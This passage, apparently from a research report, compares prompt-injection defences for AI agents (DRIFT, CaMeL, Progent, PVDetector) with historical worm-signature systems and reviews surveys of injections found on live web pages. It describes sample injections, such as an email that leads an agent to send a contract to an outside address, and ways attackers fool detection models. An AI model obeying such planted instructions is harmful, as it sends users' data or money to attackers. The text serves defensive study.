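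A prompt injection has no minimum length, and no faulty instruction in the model marks when it takes effect. But an injection that makes an agent send money or files has to produce a tool call, and software can inspect that call before it runs. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that writes new rules for each task and checks every tool call against them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the latest email from a supplier. The email contains a line telling the agent to send a contract to an outside address. DRIFT would handle the task as follows:

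1. Before the agent reads anything, a language model writes a plan based only on the user's request. The plan has one action, which is to read the inbox, and a checklist of the details that action should have.
2. The agent opens the email. Another language model looks for instructions that conflict with the user's request and removes them. Suppose that it misses the line about the contract.
3. The agent obeys the line and proposes to send an email with the contract attached.
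4. DRIFT compares this action with the plan and finds that it isn't there.
5. DRIFT checks what type of action it is. Unplanned actions that only read data can go ahead. Sending an email affects someone else, so it needs another check.
6. A language model judges whether sending the contract serves the user's request for a summary. It doesn't, so DRIFT stops the action and asks the user for approval.

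Rewording the line would not add a sending action to the plan, because DRIFT wrote the plan before the agent opened the email. The checklist covers attacks that use a planned action for a different purpose. If the user asked for a flight from Paris to London, an injection could not simply replace it with one from London to New York.

CaMeL is stricter. It uses the request to fix the sequence of actions and how data may move between them, and an interpreter enforces these limits while the agent works. In the example, the text of the email could go into the summary but could not add an action. Progent instead controls privileges, with rules that specify which tool calls an agent may make. People can write these rules in fine detail, and Progent can update them as the task progresses.

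Designs that control information flow resemble TaintCheck, since they label data by source and check how the agent uses it. But TaintCheck can follow each byte through a program, while a language model combines everything it reads. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of prompt injection threats that this prevents data from being traced through the model. Some systems use a second model to judge which input led to an action, and that judgment can be wrong. CaMeL avoids the problem by keeping outside text away from the model that writes the plan.

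### What the restrictions cost

Li and colleagues compared these defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o mini as the agent. The table shows the share of user tasks completed under attack, the attack success rate, and the tokens used on the same tasks without attacks. The tool filter is a simple defence that limits the agent to a few tools.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attack success rate | Tokens used |
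|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| Tool filter | 50.4% | 7.6% | 0.49 million |
| Progent | 45.6% | 9.4% | 2.60 million |
| CaMeL | 35.4% | 0% | 6.09 million |
| DRIFT | 50.9% | 1.4% | 2.37 million |

CaMeL stopped every attack but used more than seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Without attacks, it completed about 38% of tasks, compared with 57% for DRIFT and 64% for the undefended agent. DRIFT used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The tool filter saved tokens because the agent had fewer tool descriptions to read, but about one attack in 13 still succeeded.

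This comparison comes from DRIFT's developers, but in outside tests by Ma and colleagues on the same agent model, Progent completed more ordinary tasks than DRIFT. The two groups used different selections of tasks, and a defence's settings can also affect such results. Both groups found that CaMeL stopped every attack and completed the fewest tasks of the three defences.

Li and colleagues also switched on DRIFT's parts one at a time, which shows where the lost usefulness comes from:

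| Parts in use | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that can change | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Plan that can change, and removal of instructions | 57.3% | 1.4% |
| Removal of instructions only | 61.5% | 9.0% |

The fixed plan prevented most attacks but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about 20 percentage points. Most of the loss came from tasks that needed three or more actions, where the agent often had to react to what it found. Letting the plan change recovered 15 of those points but more than doubled the attack success rate. The last part of DRIFT reduced that rate again by removing suspicious instructions, so DRIFT's best result depends partly on a model that judges text.

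An attacker can try to mislead that model. Li and colleagues wrote injections designed to do this, which raised the attack success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%. An automated search reached 2.0%. Both attempts targeted only the part that removes instructions. Ma and colleagues' program attacked the defended agent as a whole and reached 6.4%.

Li and colleagues found that all the defences they tested did poorly on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. CaMeL completed no tasks, which they attributed to its fixed design, since it cannot handle tasks whose next step depends on something the agent has not yet read. Wang and colleagues separately tested eight defences. Some of those that control actions used up to three times as much computation as an undefended agent, while others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

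### Checking a request against the agent's role

*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a request falls outside the job a developer has given an agent, which is broader than testing for a single action. For example, a recipe assistant may have instructions to refuse questions about anything but cooking, and an attacker adds text intended to make it answer them anyway.

PVDetector uses the model's internal activity, on the theory that the model still registers the conflict with its instructions even when it gives in to the attack. The developer first collects about 30 pairs of requests, each with one forbidden and one permitted request. At each layer of the model, PVDetector represents the activity for a request as a list of numbers, *h*. It subtracts the permitted request's numbers from the forbidden one's and averages the differences over all the pairs to get a direction,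 *v*. A new request's score at that layer is

(*h* · *v*) / |*v*|,

which measures how far its activity points in the forbidden direction. PVDetector combines the scores from the most informative layers and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold.

For the recipe assistant, PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of attacks across five attack methods and three models. It flagged 0.34% to 2.68% of permitted requests. Each check took about 0.11 seconds. Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack with full access to the model and the detector. None of the 50 attempts got past PVDetector, although with so few attempts the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%.

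The recipe test may have been easy because its forbidden requests came from general collections of questions and tasks, so a detector could do well just by recognizing the topic. A second test was harder. Its agent monitored a factory production line and could read data but not change it, so permitted and forbidden requests concerned the same equipment. PVDetector also caught every attack in this test, but it flagged 3.67% of permitted requests. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many complete tasks an agent would fail because of such errors.

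The developer needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model from a provider usually don't have. The direction *v* also depends on the agent. When Wang and colleagues used the recipe assistant's direction for a travel planner, PVDetector missed 24.67% of one type of attack on one model, though it caught nearly all the others.

PVDetector would probably not help much with the supplier's email. Sending files is part of an email assistant's job, so the action fits its role even though this user didn't ask for it. Also, the attackers in the tests typed their requests directly to the agent, so the results don't show how well PVDetector would detect an instruction hidden in a document.

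### Software flaws and unwanted actions

The condition for exploiting a software flaw, such as a field being too long for its space, doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so Vigilante can check it by running the program. Whether an agent should send a contract depends on what the user wanted, which no virtual machine can test. The same tool call is an attack if the user asked for a summary and a legitimate action if the user wrote, "Read the supplier's email and send them what they need."

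Developers can probably make this difference small for many tasks, because a defence only has to understand whether the request calls for a risky action, not everything the user wants. A request for a summary clearly doesn't call for one. DRIFT's fixed plan uses this principle and reduced attack success to 2.1%. Developers can also make the condition precise by limiting the agent's job. If the factory monitor never needs to change data, its developer can remove every tool that changes data, so that no injection can make the agent use one.

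DRIFT can also ask the user for approval when a request is unclear. Li and colleagues counted each time it asked as a refusal, so their results probably understate how many tasks an agent would complete with a user available to answer. They don't report how often DRIFT would ask. Frequent questions would remove much of the benefit of having an agent, and users might start approving actions without reading the questions.

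The worm rules were also imperfect. Vigilante's filters could miss variations of two of its three test worms, and LESG estimated its length limits from traffic without knowing the true size of the buffer. Both were useful because their rules came close enough to the actual conditions for exploiting the weakness, and a rule about an agent's actions might be useful for the same reason.

However, in some tasks the right action depends on the material the agent reads. A user may ask an agent to pay an invoice, follow a configuration file or do whatever a message requests. Wang and colleagues found that many defences and benchmarks overlook such tasks, and that some defences seem effective only because they suppress material the agent needs. A plan written in advance must either block these actions or permit them before their details are known. AutoDojo's injections were most effective against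 PIGuard on tasks like these, and a filter that judges actions would face the same difficulty.

Some requests also depend on facts that neither the request nor the plan contains, as with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel refund. Approval records could settle that case, but they wouldn't help when a user hasn't decided what to allow. Of the 41 defences in Wang and colleagues' survey, 15 relied on a language model to explain how actions matched the user's intent and nine relied on people. Wang and colleagues describe accurate automatic matching as an open problem.

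Finally, an injection can do harm without causing an unusual action. In an example from Li and colleagues, the injected instruction tells the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. The agent makes only the tool calls that the user's request requires, so a rule about tool calls cannot detect the attack. DRIFT can stop such an attack only by recognizing the instruction in the text.

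The comparison with software flaws therefore holds fairly well for tasks with a clear purpose and few risky actions. These defences also avoid the race between new attacks and new signatures, because they can block the action an injection requests without first needing a sample of the injection. DRIFT writes its plan before the agent reads the attacker's text, so the attacker has no pool of training samples to poison. The evidence suggests that the comparison does not hold for open-ended tasks, because the defences either prevent the agent from doing its job or rely on another model's judgment about what the user would want, which an attacker can try to influence with new wording.

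## What observation of real attacks and deployed rules shows

Whether a signature generator is fast enough depends on the speed of real attacks. Researchers measured that speed directly for worms. For prompt injection, some of the first large surveys of live attacks appeared in 2026. They counted injections on public web pages but did not observe how often real agents followed them.

### How quickly a filter had to act

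The Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. Two years earlier, the number of machines infected by Code Red had doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer could spread as fast as the network would carry it because it fitted into a single packet and needed no reply, whereas Code Red had to wait for each target to answer.

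The Slammer worm should have been easy to filter because it always used the same port, a number that directs traffic to a particular service, and few critical services used that port. Many sites blocked it within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could, so the filters relieved the congestion without limiting the spread.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, used simulations to find out how fast a defence would have to be. They started from a standard model of epidemics. If *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, it grows at the rate

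*βi*(1 − *i*), where *β* = *rN* / 2³².

Here *r* is the number of attempts each infected machine makes per second, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² is the number of internet addresses. For a worm like Code Red, *r* was set to 10 and *N* to 360,000. A filter that recognized the worm's content kept infections to 1% if every network had it within two hours. Blocking the addresses of infected machines worked only if the system reacted within 20 minutes, because each newly infected machine had to be blocked separately.

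A content filter had 18 minutes to hold infections to 10% against a worm making 100 attempts per second, and two minutes against one making 1,000. With *r* at 1,000, *β* is about 0.084 per second, so infections double every 8.3 seconds, almost exactly Slammer's rate. Two minutes is therefore a reasonable estimate of the time available against Slammer. EarlyBird and Vigilante both needed only seconds in their tests, so these research prototypes were fast enough.

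Getting filters into enough places was a harder problem. When only the 100 largest networks filtered traffic, a worm making 100 attempts per second infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the filters reacted, because it spread along the few routes that avoided those networks. Filters at half of all customer networks could not limit even Code Red to 10% of vulnerable machines.

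These simulations also assumed that the worm's content stayed the same. Moore and colleagues noted that if every infected machine sent a different version, each needing its own signature, a content filter would do no better than a list of blocked addresses. For Code Red, that would cut the time available to respond from two hours to 20 minutes.

### Worms declined without the generators

By the time researchers had built the better generators, the worms that prompted the work were becoming rare. Newsome and colleagues wrote in 2006 that no automatic signature generator was widely deployed. The reported live trials were small, covering one university's link for EarlyBird and one home connection for Honeycomb. During the Code Red outbreak, administrators set up filters by hand on equipment they already owned.

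According to HITB, Mikko Hypponen of the security vendor F-Secure said that little new had appeared since the Sasser worm of May 2004, with one exception. Attackers still had flaws to exploit, and eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* reported that exploits normally appeared within a day or two and malware a day or two later, but that no significant worms followed.

Most explanations from the time credit changes to ordinary computers and home networks. A Microsoft manager quoted in eWeek's *Sasser* named the firewall that Windows XP Service Pack 2 turned on by default, automatic updates, and greater awareness of the need to update. The security researcher Steven Bellovin, quoted in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, pointed to personal firewalls and the address translation boxes installed in many homes and offices, which both make it hard for a worm to search for victims.

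Symantec, another vendor, saw a sudden drop in scanning by networks of hijacked computers and thought the same Windows update was probably responsible. But it also reported a dramatic increase in the number of worms aimed at Windows, according to CRN's *Symantec*. Attackers evidently kept writing worms after the largest outbreaks had stopped.

This evidence does not distinguish between the possible causes, and Microsoft had an interest in crediting its own update. Patching alone is an unlikely explanation, since Schneier (2005) observed in *The Zotob Worm* that worms using six-month-old flaws still found huge parts of the internet unpatched. The firewall explanation is more plausible, because a firewall refuses unexpected connections whatever bytes they carry, so changing its content does not help a polymorphic worm get through.

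Better detection rules may have helped against a different kind of worm, the email worm. Securelist's *The end of the Age of Worms?*, by a writer for the vendor Kaspersky, attributes a lull in these worms partly to arrests and partly to improved generic detection, which looks for features common to many attacks. It does not mention automatic signature generators.

### What the web surveys found

Khodayari and colleagues surveyed the web using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They judged that trained detectors would need too much computation to scan more than a billion pages, so they searched for 3,963 phrases instead. The phrases matched 20,350 pages, and the researchers reviewed these manually and found that about 10,700 were harmless. The false positive rate across all the pages searched was below 0.001%, but more than half of the flagged pages were false alarms.

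Google had the same difficulty in a study published in April 2026, which searched other editions of the archive. Most of its initial matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the surrounding text, and people reviewed the results.

Khodayari and colleagues added pages from two services that scan internet-connected machines, which brought their total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (a host is roughly one website). The table shows the injections' apparent purposes. Some injections had more than one.

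| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt an AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Website operators had placed 78% of the injections, often to keep AI systems away. Google also found mostly pranks, advertising and deterrents, with few attempts to steal data. It saw no significant use of the advanced data theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

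These motives complicate labelling. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the company had sent agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud used the prompts to combat abuse of its service and said it would stop. A labeller would have to decide whether a large company's security measure belongs in the suspicious pool.

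#### How varied the injections were

The 54 templates behind most of the injections may be less encouraging for signatures than they first appear, because much of the repetition comes from a few sites that put the same text on many pages. Five of the ten templates found on the most pages occurred on only one or two hosts each, and together those five make up about 28% of all the injections. A rule for one of these five would mainly protect an agent that visits those sites. Of the 363 templates, 144 occurred only once.

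The injections were more consistent in how they were hidden than in how they were worded. About 87% were placed or styled so that a human visitor would not see them, such as in page comments or in text matching the background colour. Khodayari and colleagues suggested using invisibility as a detection signal. An attacker could not avoid such a rule by rephrasing, but ordinary pages also contain hidden text, so the rule would need testing for false positives.

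#### How long they lasted

Khodayari and colleagues also checked older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. An injection was already present in 66% of the available copies from a year earlier and 93% of those from three months earlier. A rule that took a week to arrive would still be useful against injections that stay in place this long.

When the researchers loaded pages in January 2026, about three months after the archive's snapshot, 34% of the injections in displayed elements were already gone. Site owners may have removed them, or the sites may have shown an automated browser something different.

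Google repeated its search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that growth continued, the number would double about every seven and a half months. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so it is unclear how many pages the increase represents.

#### How many worked

To estimate how often these injections succeed, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

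Models obeyed injected instructions more often when they received a page as plain text (3.9% of trials), which removes the signs that a passage was hidden, than when they received its full code (1.1%). Small models given plain text obeyed most often, at 8%. The low rate for full code is partly misleading, because about 20% of those trials ended in an error, usually when the page was too long for the model. In six trials, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

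These rates are far below those that adaptive attackers achieved in laboratory tests. The web injections were fixed texts that nobody had refined against these models, and many had no serious aim. The test also measured only whether the text changed a summary, so it doesn't show how often an agent with tools would send data or money.

### Criminal use and self-replication

More serious attempts have appeared since the archive's October 2025 snapshot. The security vendor Forcepoint published its own evidence of live web injections in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another vendor, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn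 to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. Such tools could make it easier to vary an injection, so the repetition in the 2025 data might not last.

Some attackers also target the defender's software. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) described a group that put a prompt injection in a malicious script to interfere with AI-assisted analysis. A signature generator that uses a language model to read attack samples, as CAITLYN does, could face the same interference.

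Khodayari and colleagues did not find self-replication among the purposes of the injections they identified, although an agent that can send messages might in principle pass an injection on to other agents, as a worm copies itself. People or publishing software put the injections on new pages, so they spread far more slowly than a worm would. However, the survey covered public pages, so it would probably have missed any self-replicating injection that spread through private email.

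### How rules are shared and how well they work

Some early tools stored past attacks to help detect new ones. *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions* (Gakh, 2024) describes two open-source examples, Vigil and Rebuff. Both convert known injections into vectors that represent their meaning and flag a new prompt if its vector is close to a stored one. This can catch a reworded attack that an exact pattern would miss. The similarity threshold is a matter of judgment, and a loose one will also flag harmless prompts. Rebuff's developers warned of false positives.

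Agent Threat Rules, a newer project, publishes rules in an open format so that different products can use them. Each rule names the pattern it looks for and where to look, such as the text a model receives or the details of a tool call. It also includes its own test cases, with examples that it should flag and examples that it should leave alone. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* reports that the collection has more than 400 rules and gives the share of attacks they catch in eight test collections:

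| Test collection | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks found in use | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | 66.0% |
| garak, all types of attack | 38.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 1.3% |
| PromptBench | 0% |
| PromptInject | 0% |

The low figures for AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench matter less here because those benchmarks consist largely of harmful requests, which need not contain any injection. But the rules also missed most of the full garak collection. The project attributes the misses to paraphrased attacks, which its text patterns cannot match, and recommends adding other protections, including human review of risky actions. The table counts only attacks caught, so it doesn't show how much harmless text the rules would block.

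The built-in tests did not reveal these gaps. Adam Lin, who maintains the project, said "every rule in those evaluations passed its own true-positive/true-negative tests". A rule's author chooses its test cases, so passing them shows that the rule works on attacks the author thought of.

The rules address 78 of the 85 techniques in one catalogue of attack types, but a rule can address a technique and still miss most of the ways to word it. The catalogues also keep growing. In July 2026 CrowdStrike (2026), which sells detection software, added 18 techniques to its own list and put the total at over 200. This total isn't comparable with Khodayari and colleagues' 54 templates, because CrowdStrike counts methods of attack and the templates are groups of similar wording.

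#### The time from discovery to protection

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the time between the first sighting of a prompt injection and the deployment of a rule against it. The available figures each cover only one stage. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit copies rules from Agent Threat Rules once a week, so a finished rule can wait up to seven days, or three and a half on average if rules are finished at random times. That wait doesn't include the time needed to notice the attack, write the rule and test it. The production guardrail described earlier retrained its model within hours, but only after its operators had confirmed a failure.

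Developers' accounts are also incomplete. Google says its staff continually attack Gemini to find weaknesses and that outside researchers can report flaws through a reward program, but it does not say how long a fix usually takes.

A week's delay in issuing a signature would have been useless against the Slammer worm. It would be short for the injections on public web pages, many of which had been there for a year. It would probably be too long to stop an attacker who writes a new injection for each target, and such an attacker may never appear in a survey.

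### Attacks that observers cannot recognize

Worm researchers could count attacks without knowing what they looked like. Slammer sent copies of itself to random addresses, including some where no computer existed. A group at the University of Wisconsin recorded everything sent to one unused block of addresses and used it to estimate the worm's growth across the whole internet. Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000 infected machines. They knew this was a minimum because a programming error kept each copy of the worm from sending to some addresses, and they could work out the error's effect.

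A survey of prompt injection can count only the attacks its search detects. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections they collected tried to replace the model's task outright, but their search list included many variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions, so it was bound to find injections of that type. Suppose the web contained 1,000 blunt injections and 1,000 subtle ones, and a search caught 92% of the blunt ones and 40% of the subtle ones, close to the rates Munirathinam measured for his text patterns. The search would find 920 blunt injections and 400 subtle ones, so the blunt type would appear to make up about 70% of the total when it was half.

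Khodayari and colleagues describe their numbers as a lower bound for this reason. They list disguised text, languages other than English and instructions inside images among the things their search could miss. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and send a harmless page to an archive's crawler. Google's search also began with well-known phrases, so the 32% increase Google reported applies only to injections that those phrases could match.

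The same problem affects a signature generator that learns from attacks its existing rules have flagged. It receives many samples of the types it already detects and few of the types it misses, so its detection rate on those samples will overstate its real detection rate.

The surveys also cover only places that outsiders can search. Google chose public web pages because they are easy to observe, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Neither survey covers email or private code repositories, where an agent may have access to more valuable data. A security team could set up decoy mailboxes, much as worm researchers monitored unused IP addresses. The mailboxes would probably receive some mass-mailed injections, but they would not receive one written for a single company and sent only to its staff.
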